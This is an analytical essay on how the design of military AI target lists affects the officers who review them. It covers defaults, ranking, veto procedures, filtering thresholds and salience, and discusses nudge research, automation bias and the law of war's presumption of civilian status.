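Levy writes in his magazine essay that people understand statistics better as counts than as percentages, so here is the same calculation for 1,000 candidates in each of two places.

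| | Front line (30% lawful) | Town (5% lawful) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful candidates | 300 | 50 |
| Lawful candidates in the top group | 270 | 45 |
| Unlawful candidates | 700 | 950 |
| Unlawful candidates in the top group | 70 | 95 |
| Share of the top group that is lawful | 270 of 340, about 79% | 45 of 140, about 32% |

The software sorts equally well at the front and in the town, and in both places top placement multiplies the odds that a candidate is lawful by nine. The odds rise from 3 to 7 up to 27 to 7 at the front, and from 1 to 19 up to 9 to 19 in the town. An officer who responds to reasons will be fairly confident about a top entry at the front and doubtful about one in the town, where most of the top group is unlawful. An officer who gives top placement the same weight in both places and ends up equally confident is not responding to reasons in Levy's sense, because the confidence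 doesn't reflect the force of the evidence. Even at the front, 70 of the 340 top entries are unlawful, so placement alone could not replace verification.

The cue can also be worthless as evidence. If the software sorts by time of arrival, lawful and unlawful candidates may be equally likely to come first. The odds are then multiplied by one, so a prior of 30 per cent stays at 30 per cent, and an officer who favours the top entry is in the same position as the donkey voter. If the software ranks by confidence score and displays the score, an officer who has read the score learns nothing more from the ranking, and being reassured by both means counting the same evidence twice.

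A top group that can shrink also serves the officer better than a screen with a fixed number of places. The invented screen always shows 5 of 12 candidates. In the town, 12 candidates include an average of 0.6 lawful targets, so even with a perfect ranking, at most 12 per cent of the displayed entries would be lawful on average. First place on such a list shows only that the software scored a candidate above the others, all of which may be civilian.

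Does the officer have to know why the list is in that order, or is it enough that the order is a reliable cue? Parmer considers voters who favour the first name on a ballot in a country where, unknown to them, the best candidates do tend to come first. The habit would serve them well, but Parmer largely accepts that it would not be a good rule for them to reason with, because they see no reason to follow it. Levy would be more lenient, because he judges a mental process by what it responds to and not by whether the person could defend it. There is a practical argument for holding officers to Parmer's stricter view, since an officer who has no idea why the list is in that order can't tell when the cue has stopped working.

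### Making people rational and treating them as rational

Even if the ranking is reliable, the officer knows roughly how reliable, and approvals improve as a result, something may still be wrong, as Grant Rozeboom argued in a 2020 reply to Schmidt. He accepts that nudges often make people more rational, and even more self-governing, but denies that this amounts to treating them as rational. Douglas describes Rozeboom's worry as a concern about failing to recognize a person's rational authority. For example, an assistant might quietly remove the weaker applications from a pile before the manager reads it. The manager may hire better people, but the assistant has made a judgement that belonged to the manager.

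Douglas presses the point with an example he calls Thirst Drug. Prisoners drink too little water because their cafeteria is cool. The staff spray the air with a hormone the body produces when it is short of water, so that some prisoners feel thirsty and take a cup. The prisoners know about the spray and can see it, but have nowhere else to eat.

On Schmidt's standard, the spray seems to make the prisoners more rational, because thirst generally serves people's ends and the staff have adjusted conditions so that it serves them better. Levy's argument also seems to apply to the spray. The staff think the prisoners have reason to drink, and Douglas supposes that the spray works better on prisoners who are more dehydrated, so the response tracks the reason. If a shelf at eye level gives customers a reason in this way, the spray gives the prisoners one too. Yet most people would probably say that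 drugging prisoners without consent does not treat them as rational agents.

Given Douglas's example, defenders of nudging must either find a relevant difference between the shelf and the spray or accept that some brain interventions without consent do treat people as rational. One possible difference is that the spray interferes with the prisoners' bodies, and Douglas agrees that this may wrong them in its own right. If that explains all our discomfort, Levy's account of reasons can stand. Otherwise, responding to a reason, in the thin sense of reacting more strongly when the reason is stronger, is not enough to show that someone's judgement has been respected. The example depends on an intuition, and a defender who doesn't share it can accept the conclusion about brain interventions.

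Parmer adds a condition that a drug would be less likely to meet. On Parmer's account, a nudge lets a person use a rule of thumb, such as taking the first option that is good enough. The person reasons well if the rule suits the situation and they can drop it when there is reason to. Such a reason may outweigh the rule, as when a shopper expects the best item to be worth a longer search, or cancel it, as when the shopper learns that the shop has arranged its shelves to hide the better items. An officer who discovers that a list runs in order of arrival has a cancelling reason to ignore the order. Parmer asks designers to make sure that such reasons can interrupt a nudge, but knew of no study that had directly tested whether they do.

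Even a nudge that meets these conditions can be manipulative. Parmer imagines a grocer who puts the snacks with the highest profit margins by the entrance and better ones, at about the same price, by the tills. Many shoppers sensibly take the first snack that is good enough. They judge this for themselves, and could walk on if they wanted to. The grocer has still steered them to a worse snack for profit, and the plan works because they reason normally. Parmer concludes that the grocer leaves the shoppers' ability to guide themselves intact and uses it to undermine their autonomy in some other respect.

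A target list can work the same way. Suppose a designer's employer counts approvals, so the designer puts the candidates that are quickest to approve at the top, ahead of a missile launcher that takes longer to check. The officer examines each entry in turn, rejects those that are not lawful targets and approves the rest for good reasons. After 10 minutes, every approval may be sound, yet the officer may not have reached the launcher.

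## Defaults and the ready-made approval

A designer who wants quick approvals can fill in the approval beforehand, as on the invented screen, which is more direct than reordering the list. Whether that bypasses the officer's reason depends partly on why people keep defaults, and psychologists have three main explanations.

### Effort, advice and loss

The simplest explanation is that keeping the default saves effort, since changing it takes reading, thinking and a few clicks. People may also stop comparing the options and ask only whether the default is good enough. The effort of changing a default can vary a great deal. According to Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarized statement.

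People may also take a default as advice. In four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, published in 2006, the psychologists Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein found that the default people choose for others reveals their own attitudes, and that the people given a default take it as a recommendation. This is good evidence for Levy's view that nudges give people reasons, because here there is a recommendation and people recognize it. Defaults have less effect on people who doubt the intentions of whoever set them.

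The third explanation is that a default becomes the reference point from which people judge the alternatives. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, so giving up something they already seem to have feels worse than never getting it. In one experiment, labelling a policy "the status quo" made it more attractive, even though the experimenters had assigned the label arbitrarily.

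All three could affect a reviewing officer. Confirming is quicker than changing the selection, and the officer may assume that the software or an analyst selected the entry for good reason. Deselecting it may also feel like letting a target escape, even though nobody has yet established that it is a target.

Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to find out which explanation matters most. Two trained coders rated how strongly each published experiment was likely to involve each explanation. Defaults had larger effects where they looked like advice or the status quo, but not where they saved more effort. The ratings were rough, and few of the experiments varied effort as much as Chile did, so this is only weak evidence that effort is unimportant.

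### How much defaults change

The best-known result comes from a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation rose from 49 to 86 per cent, according to Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea also reported that many of the new members kept the default contribution rate and fund, a combination few earlier employees had picked. Madrian and Shea attributed this both to inertia and to employees taking the default as investment advice.

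The effect on savings was much smaller than the effect on enrolment. Choi, Laibson and colleagues, in *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), followed nine such plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raises saving by only 0.6 per cent of income in the long run, because people change jobs and withdraw much of the money when they leave. Pension savers have years to undo a default that did not suit them, but nobody can undo a strike, so the short-run figure is more relevant to targeting.

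Across 58 sets of data with 73,675 participants, Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. Where people faced a yes-or-no choice, making "yes" the default raised the share who chose it by 27 percentage points on average. The results varied widely, with 46 significantly positive, ten not significant and two significantly negative. In one of the failures, fewer parents agreed to vaccinate their sons against the human papillomavirus when vaccination was the default (52 per cent) than when it was not (75 per cent).

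These averages compare "yes" defaults with "no" defaults, so they don't show which of the two affects people's choices. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein's online experiment on organ donation included a version with no default. In that version 79 per cent chose to donate, compared with 82 per cent when donating was the default and 42 per cent when not donating was the default. Nearly all of the difference therefore came from the "no" default. Finding out which default affects people's choices on a target list would also require a version with nothing selected.

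Researchers also dispute whether nudges in general work. Journals are more likely to publish positive results than null ones, which inflates averages of published results. Mertens and colleagues, in *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), put the average effect of nudges at 0.43 standard deviations and judged this bias to be moderate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), reanalysed the same data, judged the bias severe and cut the average to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a decision, a group that includes defaults, they estimated an effect of 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23, and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one. They called the evidence on this group undecided.

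Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the corrections assume the true effects of different nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. A curve centred near zero implies that almost half of all nudges backfire, yet 91 per cent of the published estimates are positive. Researchers may have left the failures unpublished, or most nudges may have a small effect and a few a large one, and the data can't distinguish between these possibilities. An analysis of the positive results alone, corrected for selective publication, gave an average effect of 0.37, but that method can't estimate how often nudges backfire, which a choice architect needs to know.

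Other evidence suggests that ordinary nudges are weak. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) describes a comparison by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos. Nudges in academic journals changed behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points, while those in 126 trials by two American government teams that reported every result changed it by 1.4. But DellaVigna and Linos left defaults out of their main analysis, and most of the trials tested things like reminders and simpler letters. In *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025) combined 269 earlier meta-analyses, and the average effect fell from 0.17 to 0.06 after correction. However, they pooled nudges with incentives and training.

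Defaults are therefore probably among the stronger nudges, but the size of their effect is too uncertain, and depends too much on the setting, to assume that a pre-selected target would gain 27 points. Some army leaders hope for a thousand decisions an hour, and at that rate even a weak default that shifted decisions by one percentage point would change ten of them every hour. Dung adds that several objections to nudging, such as its lack of transparency, do not become proportionally weaker when a nudge is less effective.

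### Two seconds and fifty seconds

Time pressure usually made no difference in the studies that de Ridder and colleagues reviewed, but *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) found that a very short time limit greatly strengthened a default. The first experiment asked 119 people online to imagine donating a ten-cent bonus to a children's cancer charity. With two seconds to decide, 73 per cent donated when donation was the default and 31 per cent when it was not. With unlimited time, the figures were 50 and 57 per cent, not a significant difference. In a second experiment with 222 people, the figures were 86 and 32 per cent under the time limit, and 74 and 57 per cent without it.

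White and colleagues think that earlier studies missed this because nobody in them was really hurried. In one, the quick deciders took about 20 seconds and the slow ones about a minute. In another, everyone took around five minutes. They also found that the time people had mattered more than whether they felt rushed. Someone with two seconds may not have time to consider the alternative, or even to click on it.

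The officer, who has an average of 50 seconds per candidate target, is in the range where extra hurry seemed to make no difference. But if the officer spends nine and a half minutes on the first eight entries, the last four share 30 seconds, less than eight each. The experiments involved ten cents, and in the one with 119 people the choice was hypothetical, so they are a poor guide to how carefully officers would use those seconds. They do suggest that a default could have more influence at the end of a review than at the beginning.

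Extra clicks also matter because they take time away from examining candidates. Suppose an officer has ten minutes to review 12 candidates. Approving one takes 2 seconds, but rejecting one takes 40 because the officer must open a menu, choose a reason and type a comment. Approving all 12 uses 24 seconds and leaves 48 seconds to examine each one. Rejecting all 12 uses eight minutes and leaves 10 seconds for each. So an officer who expects to reject most of the list has less time to check whether that is right. Developers use explanations of rejections to improve the software, which is a good reason to ask for them, but the same reason would justify asking for explanations of approvals.

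Schmidt and Engelen note that defaults can have a considerable effect when people lack information and the options are confusing. If officers can escape a default only through the slow rejection form, it would probably fail Saghai's test of easy resistance and so count as a "behavioural prod" rather than a nudge.

### Approval and veto

A pre-selected entry still waits for somebody to confirm it. The position is different if the strike goes ahead when nobody acts. Engineers have long distinguished these arrangements with a scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 while studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In the version that Sheridan and two colleagues published in 2000, the ten levels are roughly these:

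1. The human does everything without the computer's help.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting.
7. It acts, and then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
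10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the human.

"Strike only if approved" is level 5 and "strike unless vetoed" is level 6. The Patriot air-defence system has one mode in which an operator must approve each launch and another in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The second mode exists because an incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond. A decision-support system belongs at the levels where the computer only offers options, but a headquarters could still add a veto rule, for example by letting a strike proceed if nobody objects within ten minutes. Inspecting the software would not reveal that default, because it would be in the procedure.

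The difference between the two levels is greatest when time runs out. Suppose the officer spends 75 seconds on each candidate and reaches 8 of the 12 in 10 minutes. If strikes need approval, the other 4 are not attacked. If strikes go ahead unless vetoed, forces attack all 4, though no human has looked at them. Even if 79 per cent of them were lawful targets, as in the invented front-line example, the 4 would include an average of 0.84 unlawful targets. Giving the veto to a second program might not help. Frey and Ethayarajh cite recent experiments in which AI agents were more susceptible than people to choice architecture designed for people.

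Officers can also go wrong at lower levels of automation. In a 2004 paper, Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that people using a computer's advice to redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight made significantly less accurate decisions when the advice was wrong. She took this as an example of automation bias, following a machine's advice when the available evidence shows it to be wrong. In a 2007 article, she and Stephanie Guerlain described a related simulation in which people did about equally well with 8 and 12 missiles but worse with 16.

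These experiments are about two decades old, and they used simulated missiles and much simpler software than Maven. They also don't isolate the effect of a default. A wrong recommendation can mislead people even if nothing is pre-selected, so the errors could have come entirely from misplaced trust in the recommendation. To separate the effect of the default from the effect of trust, an experimenter would have to give every officer the same recommendation and pre-select it for only half of them.

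### The presumption of civilian status

The law of war sets the opposite default. Under article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a person whose civilian status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian." Article 52 requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, are not being used to make an effective contribution to military action.

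The presumption of civilian status is narrower for objects than for people. A type of lorry that both farmers and armies drive may not count as normally dedicated to civilian purposes, so the presumption may not protect it, though it would protect a driver whose status is in doubt. The duty to verify targets in article 57 provides some of the missing protection.

The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt triggers the presumption that a person is a civilian. When Britain ratified it in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. On this reading, the default takes effect only after somebody has looked at the evidence and still can't tell.

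The United States never ratified the protocol. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, first issued in 2015, denied that customary international law contained any such presumption. A July 2023 revision requires commanders and other decision-makers to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This rule covers objects of every kind, so it would apply to the lorry. It can also be easier to satisfy than it looks, because decision-makers must judge what the information "indicates", and that information can include a software label.

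The danger is that the software removes doubt the officer ought to have. A target list does not formally classify anyone as a combatant, but Anna Greipl argues in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that it can still affect how officers categorize the people on it. She gives the example of software that looks for threats in the way people walk or behave. A civilian who uses a walking aid may not resemble anyone in the training data, and the software may flag that person as a threat. If the result fits what the officer already expects, the mistake may go unnoticed. The presumption of civilian status would protect this person only if somebody had doubts, and a pre-selected entry gives the officer less occasion to doubt.

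### Does a no-strike default bypass reason too?

How far a strike default bypasses the officer's reason depends on which of the three explanations applies. An officer who confirms to save time, or out of reluctance to give up a target, is not deliberating and would have confirmed a different entry just as readily. An officer who takes the selection as advice may be deliberating, but responds to reasons only as far as selection reliably indicates a lawful target. The officer can easily resist the default if rejecting it takes one click and there is time to look, but not if it takes 40 seconds that the officer needs for other candidates. Designers pre-select entries to save time, and it is hard to see how this could help anyone weigh the reasons for and against an attack.

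A veto arrangement goes further, because when time runs out on a candidate that nobody has examined, the officer has made no decision for a default to influence. The outcome would be the same whatever the officer knew or would have concluded. Strictly, this is no longer a nudge to the officer, since whoever set the time limit has made the choice.

The same psychology works in favour of a no-strike default. An officer may leave a candidate alone out of inertia, or because nobody seems to have recommended attacking it, or because approving a strike feels like a departure from the norm. This officer has not deliberated either, and would have left a real missile launcher alone as readily as a school bus. Schmidt and Engelen point out that removing a nudge does not make people more rational, and likewise changing the default from strike to no-strike does not make anyone think harder. If "bypass"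 means working through automatic processes, both defaults bypass the officer's rational agency.

A no-strike default and a strike default differ, however, in how they relate to reasons. The law requires verification before an attack, so the fact that nobody has examined a candidate is itself a strong reason not to attack it and never a reason to attack. When the officer has not examined the target and it remains unverified, a no-strike default therefore gives the legally right answer, while a strike default gives the wrong one.

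This doesn't make a no-strike default harmless. The default depends only on whether a target has been verified, so a launcher that the officer never reached may go on to fire at a town. Someone who thinks such losses are as bad as mistaken strikes could reject the legal presumption, and whether a protective default is justified depends partly on whose good it serves. But that person would be disagreeing about how bad each kind of error is, and a defender of the presumption can admit that it works through inertia without giving up the case for it.

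The default on the screen can also be the opposite of the legal default. A system in which every strike needs an officer's approval satisfies level 5, and its owners can truthfully say that a human approves every strike. But if each entry arrives pre-selected and approval takes one click, the default in practice is still to strike. A designer could avoid this by selecting nothing in advance, making approval and rejection equally quick, and prohibiting attacks on any candidate the officer does not reach.

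## Ranking, and targets that never reach the screen

Even with no default, a list of 12 candidate targets has an order. Position affects choices because people run out of time, stop at the first option that is good enough, or take a high position as a sign of quality. Levy's defence of nudges applies only to the last reason. An officer who thinks the ranking is worthless, and ignores it when judging each entry, may still run out of the 10 minutes before reaching the twelfth.

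### Songs, shifts and search results

Shuffling a list isolates the effect of position, because good options are then no more likely than bad ones to come first. Music Lab, an online experiment in which people chose among 48 songs, shuffled the list for some participants. Position still affected their choices, perhaps because few people will explore 48 titles, according to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). AI agents given a similar list showed less position bias than the humans.

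Outside experiments, the better options often come first, which makes the effect of position harder to measure. On an online platform for short-term jobs, the chance that a user marked a recommended job as a favourite fell by about 10 percentage points between positions 1 and 16. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports this only as a descriptive pattern, because the platform did not randomize the order and the top jobs may have suited users better. A language model that ranks options can also have a position bias. Most of the models tested in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) were hardly affected by the order in which they read about hotels, but one favoured the first hotel by about 26 percentage points.

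Ranking can also change what people believe. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), Epstein and Robertson reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Search rankings that favoured one candidate shifted voting preferences by 20 per cent or more, and the experimenters could mask the bias so that people showed no awareness of it.

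Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used the same method on three other topics: artificial intelligence, fracking and whether people are born gay. They recruited 1,137 Americans without strong opinions and gave them up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine, which listed 30 real web pages on each topic over five screens. Some participants saw the pages favouring one view first, some saw them last, and a control group saw the two sides alternate. The number of people who held the promoted view rose by 25.0, 30.9 and 17.8 per cent, relative to the number who held it before searching. In the experiment on artificial intelligence, 124 of 246 people held the promoted view before searching and 155 did afterwards, a rise of about 13 percentage points.

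One laboratory produced all these results, and the participants had little at stake. The effect may grow with use, and an officer might use the same ranking on every shift. In the first experiment of a 2025 follow-up, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, the rise was 14.3 per cent after one biased search and 22.6 per cent after three.

These experiments don't fit the view that nudges work on people who aren't thinking, because the participants had time to read and compare arguments, and any of them could have opened the last page on the list. They may have reasoned quite well from the pages they read, but those pages were a lopsided sample, and more participants would have favored the other side if the order had been reversed.

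### The same evidence in a different order

An officer also sees the evidence about a single candidate target in some order. In *Examining the Effect of Information Order on Expert Judgment*, Adelman, Tolcott and Bresnick (1993) studied whether that order affects the judgment of Patriot air-defence officers. In *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, Adelman and Bresnick (1995) gave Patriot officers the same information in different sequences, using simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, the sequence changed both how the officers identified aircraft and whether they engaged them.

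Adelman, in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, reports similar effects for two-person teams and says that the officers' first impression prevails if they can explain away the latest report. If they can't, the latest report dominates. Suppose an aircraft that seemed friendly leaves the safe corridor. An officer who can attribute this to battle damage will probably still treat it as friendly, while one who can't may now treat it as hostile.

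Deciding differently on the same facts is not necessarily a failure to respond to reasons here, because sequence can itself be evidence. An aircraft that behaves suspiciously after identifying itself is in a different position from one that does so before. The experiments also concerned successive reports about an aircraft, not a list of rival candidates on a screen, so they are most relevant to how designers lay out the evidence within each entry, for example whether the officer sees the intercepted phone call or the nearby school first.

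### Twelve candidates in ten minutes

In the invented list, a target's position can determine whether forces strike it. Suppose that half of all candidates take 30 seconds to check and half take 90, and that the officer can't tell in advance which are which. The officer works down from the top, approves every lawful target and stops after 10 minutes. Checking all 12 would take 12 minutes on average, so the officer often won't reach the bottom.

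The middle column of the table gives the chance that the officer finishes checking the candidate in each position. The last column gives the result if the officer instead has plenty of time but only one missile, and uses it on the first lawful target. That column assumes that 30 per cent of candidates are lawful, as at the invented front line, and that the ranking carries no information about which ones.

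| Position | Chance that the officer finishes checking it in 10 minutes | Chance that a lawful target here gets the only missile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 24% |
| 8 | 96% | 8% |
| 9 | 75% | 6% |
| 10 | 62% | 4% |
| 11 | 27% | 3% |
| 12 | 19% | 2% |

With 10 minutes and enough missiles, forces are certain to strike a launcher ranked fifth, but the same launcher ranked twelfth escapes 80% of the time. If the officer never scrolls past the 5 entries on the screen, every target below them escapes.

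Position also affects who bears the risk of mistakes. Suppose the officer wrongly approves one in ten of the civilian vehicles that come up for checking. A farmer's lorry then has a 10 per cent chance of being attacked if it is first on the list and about a 2 per cent chance if it is twelfth. If strikes instead go ahead unless the officer vetoes them, the risk is highest at the bottom of the list. The lorry in twelfth place then has an 83 per cent chance of being attacked, mostly because the officer is unlikely to check it.

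Every approval in these cases may be sound, but another sorting rule would have led to different strikes. So whether the ranking bypasses the officer's reason depends on whether we ask about a single approval or the whole review.

There is still a good case for ranking. An unsorted pile also has an order, usually an arbitrary one. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), which audits a tool for sorting academic job applications, observes that committees tend to read alphabetically or by date of submission, so they are tired when they reach strong candidates at the bottom. A tool that only proposes a reading order is much safer than one that rejects people, because the committee still reads every file and makes every decision. But this defence works only if the readers reach the end. A target list could meet that condition if the officer had more time or fewer entries, or if nobody could approve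 anything until the officer had opened every entry.

In the same audit, sorting 300 synthetic CVs by length put every top-tier candidate at the top, because the program that generated them wrote longer CVs for stronger candidates. A bad target ranking may likewise do well in an exercise because of some accident in how the organizers created the data.

### Off the list

The 7 candidates below the edge of the officer's screen are still options, since the officer can scroll down to them. But if the officer can't see the 188 detections below the threshold, or doesn't know they exist, the software has removed them as options, which a nudge by definition does not do.

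The officer's freedom to lower the threshold, which a defender could cite, would not make the influence easily resistible on Saghai's account. Looking at 188 detections for only 10 seconds each would take 31 minutes, three times as long as the whole review.

So the claim that people remain free to choose otherwise, which makes libertarian paternalism libertarian, can't justify the threshold. The threshold may still be justified if most of the 188 are farm vehicles, because the filter would then protect their drivers from a hurried officer's mistakes. That defense depends on the filter's accuracy, so its defenders have to support it with error rates.

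Leaving targets off the list also affects a legal duty. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers who can choose between several military objectives offering a similar advantage to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Officers can compare only the objectives they know about. If the filter has left out a launcher in an empty field, an officer may in good faith approve a strike on another beside a clinic, believing it is the only way to stop the shelling.

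In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, uses the title phrase for a way of working in which AI determines which options reach a commander. The commander sees a single "best" target and is left to approve it rather than choose among options. In automation bias, by contrast, the commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software ranks highest. Talbert argues that the two problems need different remedies. Training people to be sceptical of advice may help with automation bias, but people can't be sceptical about a target they have never heard of. Talbert would have military doctrine require systems to show alternative targets, competing explanations and uncertainty, even if this slows things down.

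In a training exercise, Talbert's team played the enemy and used AI to monitor a hotel's security cameras. An opposing role-player left by a side exit with his head lowered, wearing a simple disguise, and the system moved that camera's feed down the list. The team found him only because another sensor suggested that he had left and an analyst who rewound the footage recognized his uneven walk. Talbert offers this as an illustration, not as proof. It shows that omissions are hard to catch because the list contained no sign that anything was missing.

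An enemy can exploit the same weakness. Talbert cites reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real weapons, and one side lost about half its forces. An enemy whose decoys fill the top 5 places has in effect become the officer's choice architect.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, suggest why even a trained officer might not keep in mind that a target list is incomplete. They point to a habit that Kahneman called "what you see is all there is". People build the best story they can from the information in front of them and treat missing information as if it did not exist. The paper applies this to the lists that Israeli systems reportedly produced in Gaza. An officer can easily see the targets on such a list, but assessing them, rejecting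 them or thinking of a different course of action takes effort. The evidence for the habit comes from general psychology, and the paper did not test it on officers.

An older experiment comes close to a test. St. John (1998), in *The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare*, showed 16 US Navy officers printed snapshots of eight tense situations in the Persian Gulf, for up to 15 seconds each, and asked what orders they would give. Each snapshot included a list of possible responses to an aircraft, in one of three versions:

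- a full list, from monitoring the aircraft to preparing to fire on it;
- a short list tailored to the type of aircraft, which for apparent airliners and civilian helicopters contained only five mild responses;
- a full list with colours to mark the responses that suited that type of aircraft.

The officers knew that they could give any order, whether or not it was on the list, but the short list still led them to give milder orders about the apparently civilian aircraft. Officers who saw the colours responded much as they did to the plain full list. The officers rated the threat from each aircraft about the same in all three versions, so the short list seems to have changed which responses they considered rather than what they thought was happening. St. John noticed that officers often went down the list, sometimes with a forefinger, deciding on each item in turn. The eight more experienced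 officers were just as susceptible as the others.

The sample was small, so the findings of no difference are weak evidence. The short list also had no significant effect for apparently hostile aircraft, though it did have one in an earlier experiment. The lists contained responses to one aircraft, while a target list contains rival targets. An officer can still recall from training a response that the list omits, but not a launcher that only the software has detected, so omission may well matter more for targets than it did in this experiment.

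### Whether to strike at all

A list can also leave out the option of attacking nothing. A row for "strike none of these" would look odd on a target list, and an officer deciding which entries to approve may never ask whether the army should attack anything there that day. In Talbert's account of the reports about Lavender, options other than striking are either never shown to the reviewer or only nominally available.

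In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In their example, the software presents a ranked list of targets with confidence levels, sources and estimates of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the only available munition has a larger blast radius, and an officer, a commander and a military lawyer weigh the extra danger to civilians against the risk that the target escapes. They could still call off the strike, but by this stage that would mean losing a target, and loss aversion, which helps to explain why defaults work, may make them reluctant to do so.

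The legal scholars Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany are more concerned about the number of targets than about the layout of the list. As Shereshevsky (2026) summarizes their argument in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, the law of war doesn't require armed forces to attack every lawful target. Forces often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they can't find and strike everything. The last of these limits is disappearing. A human staff might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Forces then come closer to attacking everything the law permits, and destruction can increase greatly without anybody breaking the law.

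This argument applies even if the officer deliberates carefully about each candidate and approves only lawful ones. Suppose each strike is proportionate on its own and forces expect it to kill one civilian. Fifty such strikes a day would kill 1,500 civilians in a month, but that total appears in none of the 50 entries.

Having more targets can also leave reviewers less time for each. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time pressure caused by the situation, such as the half hour or less before a nuclear missile lands, from time pressure created by an organization. They put the reported Israeli practice in the second group. One of +972 Magazine's sources described an increase from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and another said that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they generated. A reviewer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was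 a man. If these accounts are right, commanders could have given the reviewers more time, because nothing about the targets required such haste.

Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument about restraint is theoretical. Without such systems, armies in a bitter urban war might cause less destruction, or they might strike as much as human staffs could manage. A long list could help civilians if a commander with 50 lawful options picks the 5 that endanger the fewest people and intends to stop there. Shereshevsky and Shany consider several responses, including a presumption that a strike is illegal if software helped select the target and civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, and a rule that permits such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high value" is hard to define and that stricter limits could encourage the other side to hide among civilians.

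### Human staffs filter too

Armies filtered and ranked targets long before they had this software, and no commander has ever seen every possible target. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes an Israeli directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts who turn drone footage, intercepted calls and other data into targets. The US corps that Chabrier-Montijo described also vetted detections against its own standards before anyone approved a strike. Talbert accepts that the failure is not new, and blames the software less than the institutions that reward speed.

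This objection refutes any claim that software introduced omission into targeting. Software is better in one respect, because it can keep a record of all 188 detections and their scores, while an analyst who dismisses a blurry shape may leave no record of it. But hundreds of analysts make different mistakes, and one may catch what another overlooks, whereas a single threshold makes the same kind of mistake every time. A commander can also ask an analyst why a launcher is missing from the list and get reasons. And if Shereshevsky and Shany are right, the slowness of human staffs also acted as a restraint.

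Another defense of the Israeli systems appears in an article in JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists. It stresses that the army uses the systems only in the early stage of gathering intelligence, and that later stages include corroboration and review by legal advisers. If this is what happens, the later stages are a serious safeguard against approving someone who should never have been on the list. They don't catch omissions, because reviewers check only the entries that survived the early stage.

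Somebody could check a sample of the detections the filter drops. A prototype hiring tool in *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) can account for uncertainty when it ranks applicants, which brings different people to the top, and it shows a second table of the applicants it is least certain about. A similar table on a reviewing officer's screen would be risky, since it would list candidates whose status is in doubt, and the law presumes that such people are civilians. It would be safer to have an auditor with no power to approve strikes examine the dropped detections. Suppose 4 of the 188 dropped detections are real launchers and the auditor examines 5 at random. The auditor would find at least one launcher only about one time in ten, but over 20 such lists the chance would be 89 per cent. The finding would come too late for any particular strike, but it would show what kind of target the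 filter tends to miss.

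## Highlighting, labels and confidence scores

Even when the officer has time to read an entry, the display affects where the officer looks and what the officer believes before looking closely. A coloured box draws the eye to one part of an image, and dimming a symbol draws it away from another, without the officer deciding where to look. A flashing light catches attention in much the same way. Unlike a box, a label such as "rifle" makes a claim about the object, and that claim can be false. A confidence score beside the label, such as 0.92, gives the officer a starting point for deciding how far to believe it.

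### When emphasis manipulates

A display can mislead even if everything on it is true. The philosopher Robert Noggle explains how in *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018), which compares two theories of manipulation. If manipulation is a kind of pressure, like nagging, salience nudges seem harmless, because a customer faces no penalty for ignoring an apple placed at eye level. Noggle prefers to see manipulation as a kind of trickery. On this view, a salience nudge manipulates if it makes a fact stand out more than its actual relevance and importance to the decision justify, but not if it merely highlights a fact that is true and important.

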